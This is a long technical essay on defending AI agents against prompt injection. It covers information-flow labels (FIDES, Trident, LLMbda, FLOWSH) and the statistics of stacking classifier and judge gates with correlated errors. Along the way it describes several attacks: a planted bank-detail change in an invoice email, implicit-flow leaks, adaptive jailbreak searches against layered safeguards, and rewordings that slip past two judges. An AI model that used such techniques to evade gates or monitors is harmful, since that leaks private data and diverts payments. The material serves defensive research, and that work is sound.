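Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system that decides from the origin of data instead of its content. It attaches a provenance label to everything an agent handles. One part of the label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES combines ("joins") their labels:

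T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ⊔ {Ben, Carl, Dee} = {Ben, Carl}

One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. The system works in three steps:

1. *Label the sources.* Each tool attaches labels to the fields it returns. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so that field may count as trusted. The body of the email is untrusted because a stranger can write anything there.
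2. *Carry the labels through the model.* It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. This is Biba's looser version applied to a conversation.
3. *Check each tool call.* An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and every argument that matters, is trusted. Data may leave only if all its recipients are among its permitted readers.

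On its own, the second step would make the whole conversation untrusted after one email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. A separate model without tool access can read a variable and answer questions about it. Each answer goes into another variable with its own label.

The list of readers could replace the data rule's classifier. Suppose a landlord's tenant file lists {landlord, letting agent} as its readers. Any email that the assistant writes with the file in its context inherits that list, so the gate blocks the email if the recipient is a plumber. Rewording the email or translating it into Portuguese doesn't change the list. But this is a different rule. It blocks "please come on Tuesday" if the assistant wrote that with the file in its context. It also lets through the sentence about the tenant's chemotherapy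 if the landlord typed it into the chat, because FIDES treats the user's own messages as public by default.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with attacks planted in the data the agent read. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted data in variables, without checking tool calls, reduced that number to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. The labels in this test were almost guaranteed to be right, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. Someone who deploys such a system has to work out for themselves which fields an attacker could write to.

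FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent sends a message when a balance is high and none when it is low, an observer learns something about the balance from whether a message was sent. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL, a similar system that tries to track such choices but can get them wrong. In the example, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if a secret balance is low. CaMeL updates the variable's label when the program takes that branch. When the program skips the branch, the variable stays labelled public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used a proof checker to prove that its labels account for skipped branches. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from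 whether a program finishes.

### One invoice from arrival to payment

*Trident* (2026) follows a request that is harder for such systems. A user writes that their manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and some other requests. The user asks the assistant to deal with the email and pay from the team account. Somebody has planted a line in the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

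In FIDES, the mail tool returns the email, and the body goes into a variable marked untrusted. The planning model asks a separate model to extract the amount and the account number, which are also stored in untrusted variables. The planning model then proposes a transfer with those two variables as arguments. If the policy requires a trusted account and a trusted amount, the gate blocks the transfer or asks the user. This stops the theft, but the gate would also block an honest invoice or ask the user about it.

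Trident divides the agent among three models. One plans but never reads untrusted text, another reads the text but has no tools, and the third writes the rules for the task before anyone opens the email. A gate checks the output of all three. It handles each part of the payment differently:

| Value | Where it comes from | How the gate uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an invoice? | the reading model's yes or no | the planner may see the answer |
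| Which vendor sent it? | the reading model's choice among three vendors on file | the planner may see the answer |
| Account | the vendor's record | payment goes only to this account |
| Amount | the email, by way of the reading model | the planner never sees it; the gate accepts up to $5,000, once |

The gate rejects the planted account number, without asking the user, because the number came from the email. The amount also came from the email, but no trusted record contains it, so Trident accepts it under a cap. A forged email can still make the assistant overpay the caterer or pay the wrong vendor, but the loss is at most $5,000 and the money goes to a business that the company already knows. A company that keeps purchase orders could make the amount checkable too by comparing the invoice with the order.

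Trident also measures how much the email can steer the planner. An answer with *k* possible values counts as log₂ *k* bits, so the yes-or-no question costs 1 bit and the choice of vendor about 1.58. Each success or failure message that might depend on hidden data costs another bit. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for these messages. (β is not a miss rate here.) With the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, the planner's behaviour depends only on the trusted inputs and the answers it has received. An attacker can therefore bring about at most

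2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. The two questions about the invoice allow 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

The number of possible courses of action grows quickly over a whole task. In Trident's own benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for status messages, depending on the model. Even the two lowest figures, 24 bits in total, allow almost 17 million courses of action. In the main experiments the budgets were too large to stop anything, and *Trident* credits the results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's review.

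### Endorsing an answer from a short list

An agent sometimes needs to treat an answer derived from untrusted text as trusted, which is called *endorsement*. Garby and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sorts incoming mail into a few categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The sending tool accepts only trusted text, so it would reject a category derived from a stranger's email. The program therefore maps the model's answer to a fixed list of categories and explicitly endorses the result. With *n* categories, the stranger can influence the reply by at most log₂ *n* bits and can't insert any text of their own.

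Because endorsement is a separate instruction in LLMbda, a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing data as trusted can't make secret data public. Their agent writes its own endorsements before it sees any outside data. With one model, it completed 36 of 48 runs of banking tasks with endorsement and 30 without. With another model, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. These differences are within the margins of error but in the expected direction, and no attack succeeded with either model.

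A limit in bits works well when the attacker has to convey something. Redirecting a payment to an arbitrary 16-digit account takes log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53 bits, and an answer chosen from four categories carries at most 2. The limit is less useful when a gate relies on a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model reads an outgoing email and answers "does this contain personal data?", and the gate endorses the answer. The attacker can influence at most one bit, but the email already contains the patient's name and the attacker's address, so a false "no" is all the attacker needs.

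The limit is based on the number of possible outcomes, not on how bad each one is. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, because the answer carries so little information. A false yes to that question puts an unwanted entry in a calendar, but a false no about personal data releases a medical record, so the miss rate still matters. *Trident* acknowledges the same limitation, that a false answer of the right form reaches the planner and that one bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it.

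### Who gave the instruction

Some questions that engineers put to a judge are about where text came from. Whether "send the file to Dana" is authorised may depend on whether it came from the user or a web page. Ray tested whether language models use an instruction's source when they can see it.

Ray took the final action from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and built two versions of its context. In one, the instruction came from the user and an unrelated piece of text came from a tool. The other swapped the two sources. The action and the wording were identical to the last byte, so a judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. Under Ray's policy only the user can authorise an action, so a good judge should give the version with the tool's instruction a higher risk score. The measure is

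Pr[*s*(tool) > *s*(user)] + ½ Pr[*s*(tool) = *s*(user)],

which is 0.5 for a judge that ignores the source and 1 for a judge that always ranks the pair correctly.

| Judge | Right order | Equal scores | Wrong order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | .500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | .561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | .967 |

The smallest judge gave both members of every pair the same score. The middle one never ranked a pair wrongly, but it gave equal scores in 108 of the 123 pairs, even though its input included the source. The 7-billion-parameter judge did well, and current frontier models are far larger. But the test measures only the order of two scores, so even a correctly ranked pair could fall on the same side of the gate's threshold. The test also doesn't estimate accuracy on the varied records of real agents.

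A provenance label records the source directly. A gate that reads the label would get all 123 pairs right, because the source defines the right answer. A message from a web page that claims to come from the user would still carry the web page's label. Similarly, if an invoice describes its sender as a verified supplier, that claim would keep the invoice's label when a model copies it into a form. The label can't show whether an instruction from the user was wise or whether "the file" included the medical annex.

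### What a signed score proves

If no checkable fact can replace a judged input, the gate can at least make sure that it receives the score the classifier gave. The service that runs the classifier can sign a record containing the score, the model version and a hash of the email's body, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Before sending the email, the gate computes the hash of its body again. If the assistant has added a paragraph since the classifier read the email, the hashes differ and the gate rejects the score.

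The signature identifies who produced the record, but the service could have run a cheaper model than the one it names. *Secure hardware* addresses this. A processor runs the classifier in protected memory and signs a hash of the code it loaded. The gate then relies on the maker of the chip, and researchers have extracted signing keys from chips of this kind. A *proof of inference* relies on mathematics instead. The service commits to a fixed set of weights *w* and proves, without having to reveal them, that

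*f*_*w*(*x*) = *s*

for this exact text *x*, where *f*_*w* is the classifier with those weights and *s* is the score. A gate can check such a proof quickly, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model.

These methods check only that a score is authentic, so a wrong score, even one from a classifier with a backdoor, can carry a valid proof. Sender authentication has the same limit. If someone has broken into the caterer's mailbox, an invoice sent from it passes every check on the address.

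Authenticity matters indirectly for accuracy, because a measured miss rate applies to the running gate only if the gate uses the weights the team tested. A proof of inference can establish that it does, but not that today's emails resemble the ones in the test.

### Whether a gate can do without judges

Some designers want no language model in the decision. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that draft plans for responding to cyberattacks, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. They rejected using a second model to judge the plans against the security team's rules, because its verdicts can vary between runs and are hard to audit. A rule engine gives the same answer every time, lists the rule behind each change to a plan and isn't affected when a vendor updates its model.

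The experiment used 200 real incidents from a financial institution, and two language models drafted 800 plans for responding to them. When the prompt included the rules, the share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule engine then removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, and no plan lost any step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident.

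This is good evidence against relying on a prompt to enforce rules, but weaker evidence that strict enforcement has no downside. The models could choose from only five actions. Of the 466 removals, 431 were the action "restore host", which appears in none of the analysts' records, so removing it could not have counted as a loss. The approvals for the analysts' own actions came from a table mapping tasks to actions, not from approval logs. Barbieri and colleagues could leave out the judge because every active rule required a recorded approval, which is a checkable input.

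When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules from the prompt of ToolGuardian's language model but kept the facts, its score on the 20 run-time scenarios fell from 20 to 15. The model wrongly blocked four permitted actions and allowed one forbidden one. They conclude that such models can help interpret a policy inside a structured process but are less convincing as the sole authority.

They also warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". When their engines had the most evidence about each tool, the logic program and the language model each rejected two of eight harmless tools, and the hand-written scores rejected five. A harmless tool for controlling a terminal has the same powers as a malicious one, so a rule based only on powers will reject both every time.

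Much of this disagreement is about whether a model should *apply* the rules. An ordinary program can do that for the email assistant, so there is little reason to use a model. But the data rule needs a model to supply a fact that nobody has recorded, and SOCpilot's experiment doesn't address that use. A team can drop the classifier only by changing the rule, for instance to one about which files the assistant has read.

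Changing the rule usually makes the assistant less useful. Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks an agent completed with GPT-4o, first without protection and then with FIDES:

| Kind of task | No protection | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 48% |

Newer models make better use of the hidden variables, but many failures occur because the policy works as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

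A person can approve the blocked actions. When *Trident* reran FIDES on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 38% of harmless tasks without approvals and 85% with a user who granted every request, compared with 87% for an agent with no protection. This left the user with most of the work of deciding which actions to allow. On Trident's own benchmark, where nearly every task depends on what an untrusted document contains, FIDES completed 3% without approvals. Trident completed between 54% and 74% of those tasks under attack, depending on the model, and needed about one approval per task. Up to 4.8% of attacks there succeeded if the user granted every request, and none did if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action.

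Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison makes labels look worse than they are, because real agents without them also keep asking for permission. Their system, built on FIDES, shows the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions that would need approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email and the agent does all ten, whereas FIDES would ask ten times. These endorsements and the better planning cut requests by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES.

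A person's endorsement can be as careless as the approvals Anthropic's paid testers gave, and more depends on it. Someone who endorses a long email but misses one planted line has approved whatever the agent does because of that line. The equivalent for secrecy would be a single decision that a document is no longer private. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether private data may be sent out depends too much on the situation. The data rule covers that kind of decision, so a user would still have to approve each email.

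Labels can reduce the number of such decisions even where actions are hard to predict. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where one short command can start other programs and touch many files. The system runs each command in isolation, records which files it reads and which servers it contacts, and holds back changes to files until it has checked the labels. Compared with a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, the system reduced requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office tasks, while the share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points. On a benchmark of command-line work, requests per completed task fell by a factor of 22.5 and completion by 9.7 points.

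For the email assistant, labels can replace the classifier when personal data comes from a known file, and the approved list already covers the recipients. The classifier is still needed for text with no useful label, such as what the landlord types into the chat. A cautious team would let the classifier block emails that the labels allow, but never release one that the labels block.

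## Adding signals and counting how many are independent

When a rule still needs a classifier, an engineer can add more classifiers so that one may catch what another misses. Suppose three classifiers read every outgoing email. Each misses 5% of the leaks and falsely flags 4% of the harmless emails, and the gate blocks an email if any of them flags it. A leak gets out only if all three miss it. We can't calculate how often that happens from their individual miss rates alone, because it also depends on whether they tend to miss the same leaks.

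### Three judges and three voting rules

If the misses are independent, all three judges miss the same leak 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), or once in 8,000 leaks. If the judges miss exactly the same leaks, the figure is 5%, and the extra judges catch no additional leaks.

Now suppose that a tenth of each judge's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a language that none of them handles well, and that the rest are independent. All three judges then miss 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of leaks because of the shared cause, and independent misses that coincide add only 0.009 percentage points. The combined miss rate is about 40 times the rate for fully independent judges, and a fourth judge with the same weakness would hardly lower it. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of misses the *beta factor*.

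Adding judges also increases false alarms, because the gate blocks a harmless email if any judge flags it. If three judges each flag 4% of harmless emails, the gate blocks at least 4% of them (when all three flag the same emails) and at most 12% (when no two flag the same email). Ray proves limits of this form for any pattern of overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. Of the 950 harmless emails in the earlier example, one judge would block 38 and three independent judges would block about 110.

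The gate could instead block when at least two judges flag an email, or only when all three do. The table gives both error rates for each rule. In the middle columns, a tenth of each judge's errors have a shared cause.

| Gate blocks if | Misses: independent | Misses: a tenth shared | Misses: identical | False blocks: independent | False blocks: a tenth shared | False blocks: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
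| any judge flags | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 5% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4% |
| at least two flag | 0.73% | 1.1% | 5% | 0.47% | 0.78% | 4% |
| all three flag | 14.3% | 13.4% | 5% | 0.006% | 0.40% | 4% |

A majority vote improves on a single judge in both respects if the errors are independent or nearly so, but otherwise it can do worse. Suppose each pair of the three judges misses 2.5% of all leaks while the third judge catches them, and there are no other misses. Each judge then misses 5% of leaks, but the majority misses 7.5%. The unanimous rule releases a leak whenever any judge misses it, so it suits a gate where false blocks are the more serious error. Blocking on any flag suits the data rule, because nobody can recall a leaked email. The less often all the judges miss the same leak, the more this helps.

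Multiplying the miss rates of separate judges takes far less testing than measuring their combined miss rate directly. A team needs about 24,000 leaks with no misses to support a miss rate of 0.0125% directly. Three judges with miss rates of 5% each would reach that figure if their misses were independent, and supporting 5% for each, with 95% confidence in all three claims together, takes 80 leaks per judge with no misses. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined this shortcut for automated driving, where direct testing would take an impractical number of labelled images. They point out that the reduction in testing comes entirely from the assumption of independence, which itself needs evidence.

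Even a modest correlation matters. If two judges miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of leaks, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

Pr[both miss] = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two judges each miss 5%, their joint miss rate is 0.25% + *r* × 4.75%, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 2.2%.

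### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities, with no contact between them, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. The specification included 15 geometric conditions. A version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference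 program.

Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of these failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in the geometric calculations. The inputs were random, so no attacker was looking for shared weaknesses.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that programmers can work entirely separately and still produce this result, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. Given the input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaged over inputs,

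Pr[both fail] = E[*d*(*X*)²] = (E[*d*(*X*)])² + Var(*d*(*X*)).

The squared average is the probability of coincident failure if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes coincident failures more common than they would be under independence.

The effect can be large. Suppose each judge misses 1% of the obvious leaks and 41% of the subtle ones, and one leak in ten is subtle. Each judge then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of leaks overall. The judges err independently on any given leak, yet the share of leaks that all three miss is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³ = 0.69%, which is 55 times the 0.0125% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.30, solely because they judge the same emails.

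Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance:

Pr[both fail] = E[*d*_A(*X*)] · E[*d*_B(*X*)] + Cov(*d*_A(*X*), *d*_B(*X*)).

The covariance can be zero or negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is unlikely with a second judge of the same kind as the first, because the same emails will probably be hard for both.

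Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Taking a majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131.

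*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the improvement from such voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority votes of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of that ideal improvement. The figure fell below 30% when all programs came from one model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Neither study included an attacker.

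### Errors that language models share

The evidence on errors is similar for a gate's judges, which classify text rather than write programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on existing benchmarks and on rating job applicants, with no attacker involved. On one benchmark, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. On another benchmark, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

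Models from the same company agreed more often on the two benchmarks. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors than pairs of less accurate ones, even when the analysis accounted for the company. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if the models come from different companies.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, so it isn't a joint miss rate. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often both err. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A language model that labels the test emails may likewise make the same mistakes as the classifier, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

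Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much errors overlapped among nine models from seven families acting as judges. The main test had 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label. The mean correlation between two judges' errors, across all 36 pairs, was 0.391.

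A formula from survey statistics turns this correlation into a number of votes. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors. If *k* judges have errors with equal variance and a mean correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. An average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

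The nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and the first five already supplied 1.96 independent votes. As the number of judges *k* grows, the effective number of independent judges *n* approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same correlation *r* could not take the panel past that.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using an established statistical method for combining unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, 9% of those answers were wrong.

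No attacker crafted Kohli's items, and many were chosen because people disagree about them. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose, so judges might share fewer errors on clear-cut leaks.

### Pattern rules beside model judges

For a gate that blocks on any flag, the relevant count is how many independent layers would produce the joint misses that actually occurred. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as

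*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. Two layers with identical misses score 1. Applied to Kohli's panel, in which all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, the formula gives 2.6, so a panel that averages like two independent judges also fails together like fewer than three.

Yang measured stacks of one rule layer and four language-model judges on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a gate should block. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns and uses no model. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the forbidden actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of forbidden actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%. The rule layer and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were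 independent.

When verdicts that sent the action to a person were counted as misses, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rule layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from another company overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company overlapped with each other.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its contribution. Yang added one more layer to each of the four possible panels of three judges and totalled the additional actions it caught. The rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. When referrals to a person also counted as catches, the totals were 31 for the rule layer and 21 for the fourth judge. Yang then added patterns that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The improved layer still caught no more of the actions that three judges had missed, because the new patterns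 found actions that judges already recognised.

Yang cautions that the test detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish that they are independent. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate association, and all the actions came from the project that developed the rule layer. On 558 risky commands from another team, the rule layer missed 77%, and its pairs with the judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

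None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers. The rules and the judges take the same text as input, and an attacker who knew the rules' patterns could write an action that matched none of them, then reword it until the judges passed it too.

### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did include an adaptive attacker. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around an older open language model and ran an automated search for prompts that would get it to answer 100 harmful requests. The search used knowledge of which safeguard was in place to adjust its prompts. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, two small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a separate *guard model* with 8 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers.

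For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the lists of requests on which the attack succeeded. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures alone don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly with *no* safeguard, the lists from different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards differed clearly from that level. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the association, which is broadly consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

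This shows that a correlation means little until somebody has measured how much of it would appear anyway, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are independent. The attacker also used a different prompt against each safeguard, so these figures describe which *requests* are vulnerable, not how likely two safeguards are to miss the same text.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because the guard model stopped nearly everything. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference. In a second type of attack, where a language model rewrote its own prompts, 19% got past the guard model. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt containing a machine-made string of odd characters but none of the fluent prompts. How much a safeguard blocks, and how much it adds to the others,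 therefore depends on the attack.

Estimates assembled from separate measurements were also too optimistic. Wherever enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison, more got through the complete stack than estimated. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%.

An attacker may not even need to attack each judge separately. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a second language model repeated 99 to 100% of one set of errors that an attacker's text had induced in the first. Two models built only to choose among fixed answers repeated fewer of them, one 10 to 12% and the other 74 to 75%. Ray saw a weaker version of this with two judges of 32 and 70 billion parameters. For 41% of a selected group of 34 violations, one of 12 prepared rewordings got past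 both judges.

### Fault domains

Judges can also fail together because they rely on the same fact. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) calls the set of reviewers that one fault can affect a *fault domain*. Data centres apply the same idea by keeping copies of a file on machines with different power supplies, so that one power cut can't make every copy unavailable.

Suppose five AI reviewers decide whether an email may go to a contractor, and the gate releases it if three approve. Three of them check the contractor's status in the same outdated directory, which still lists the contractor even though they left in the spring. Those three can reason correctly from that record and still approve, which is enough to release the email. If all five used the directory, the log would show five approvals out of five, but the decision would be no more reliable. Using models from five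 different companies wouldn't help, because they would still be relying on the same record.

He and Yu count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If *D*(*c*) is the set of reviewers that fault *c* can reach and the rule needs *m* approvals, the count is

κ = the smallest number of faults whose sets *D*(*c*) together contain at least *m* reviewers.

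In the example, κ is 1 because the stale directory reaches three reviewers and the rule needs three approvals. If no fault reaches more than *r* reviewers, κ is at least *m*/*r*, rounded up. κ can't exceed *m*, because *m* separate mistakes by *m* reviewers are always enough.

Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise κ. The three reviewers who could release the email before can still do so, and the same fault can still make all three wrong. With nine reviewers, there are more groups of three that might all be wrong. Requiring four approvals makes the gate stronger, because the stale directory then has to coincide with another fault. So does having some of the three use a different source, such as the current payroll.

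A gate that blocks on any flag already requires every judge to approve, so each added judge adds one required approval. But κ increases only if the faults that could mislead the other judges can't also mislead the new one.

The count depends on which faults someone has listed. Two reviewers who query different services appear separate, but if an engineer discovers that both services read the same database, κ falls from 2 to 1. Finding another shared source can only lower κ or leave it unchanged, so a high value based on incomplete records is weak evidence. κ also counts faults without measuring how likely they are. He and Yu support the idea with proofs and simulations but report no measurements from working agents.

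### The limit on judges that read the same text

Suppose three judges read only the body of the email. Whether they vote, average their scores or debate, their joint decision depends only on the body and perhaps on chance. The committee is therefore one more rule that uses this information, and Ray's best trade-off curve already covers every such rule. No combination of judges can do better than the best possible test on that text, so a hundred judges that see only "the tenant in 4B" have the same lower limit on their errors as one judge.

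Adding information can lower the best curve but never raise it, because a rule can ignore any signal that doesn't help. The curve drops only if the new information helps distinguish leaks from harmless emails. A coin toss is independent of every judge, but it doesn't help tell them apart. If the gate also blocked an email whenever the coin came up heads, it would miss half as many leaks but also block half the harmless mail.

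Real judges are not the best possible test, and for that reason combining them can still help. Each score is a rough summary of the text, and some of its error is specific to the model that produced it. Averaging cancels part of that error. Ray's synthetic classifier, whose average scores for leaks and harmless emails lie 2.5 standard deviations apart, gives an idea of the size of the effect. If *k* such scores have normally distributed errors with correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the separation by √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)), the square root of the number of effective votes in Kohli's formula. At a 5% miss rate, the averages would do as follows:

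| Scores averaged | Correlation of errors | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 20% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4% |
| unlimited | 0.4 | 1% |

Ray observed a smaller gain with real judges. The best of the three judges had an AUC of 0.814 on the AgentDojo items, and the average of all three judges' scores had an AUC of 0.839. With only 132 items, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

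A team can use a combined score safely without knowing how correlated the judges are. It can choose in advance how to combine the scores, for instance by taking the average or the highest, and then calibrate the combined score on violating emails as it would a single classifier's. Taking the highest score is the same as blocking an email when any judge's score exceeds the common threshold. The conformal limit applies to the combined score however correlated the judges are, but it still fails if an attacker rewrites the emails.

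Gottschalk and colleagues offer some evidence that adding new information reduces the overlap in errors more than adding new models does. They trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, but the errors still had a correlation close to 0.60. Penalising the networks for making the same mistakes could reduce the mean correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still not independent. The experiments were small, used simple images and did not include an attacker.

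### Choosing a second signal

Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms, and the results for pattern rules support this when nobody is trying to get past them. Against somebody who writes the text, a better criterion is where a signal gets its evidence, because two mechanisms that read the same text are both open to its author. For the data rule, a team could proceed as follows:

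1. *Sort the known misses by cause.* Take the leaks that the classifier missed in testing and record why each one got through. The email may have depended on facts outside the text, described somebody without naming them, come from an unfamiliar kind of source, or been disguised on purpose.

2. *Find evidence that the commonest cause doesn't affect.* If most misses depend on missing context, a lookup of flat numbers and names in the tenant register would catch "the tenant in 4B", which a judge that reads only the body cannot recognise as a leak. It would not catch "the tenant upstairs". If disguise is the main worry, a provenance label is a better choice, since rewording doesn't alter it. Another language model with the same input addresses neither problem.

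3. *Trace both signals back to their sources.* List the records, models, training labels and intermediate programs that each one relies on, and look for anything that appears twice. Suppose the register lookup uses a language model to pick out the names in an email. A planted instruction that lowers the classifier's score may also persuade that model to report no names, so the lookup should search the text with ordinary code.

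4. *Run both signals on the same leaks and count the joint misses.* If the classifier misses 15 of 300 leaks and the lookup catches all 15, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 0.99%. Even if each signal misses 5% on its own, the team can't claim the product, 0.25%, without about 1,200 leaks and no joint miss. Testing the lookup only on emails that the classifier missed doesn't avoid the cost. Showing that the lookup misses at most 5% of those takes 59 of them, and at a 5% miss rate the team would need about 1,180 leaks to find that many.

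5. *Attack the pair.* Ask the testers for single emails that get past both signals. Two separate collections, each aimed at one signal, can't show how often one email defeats both.

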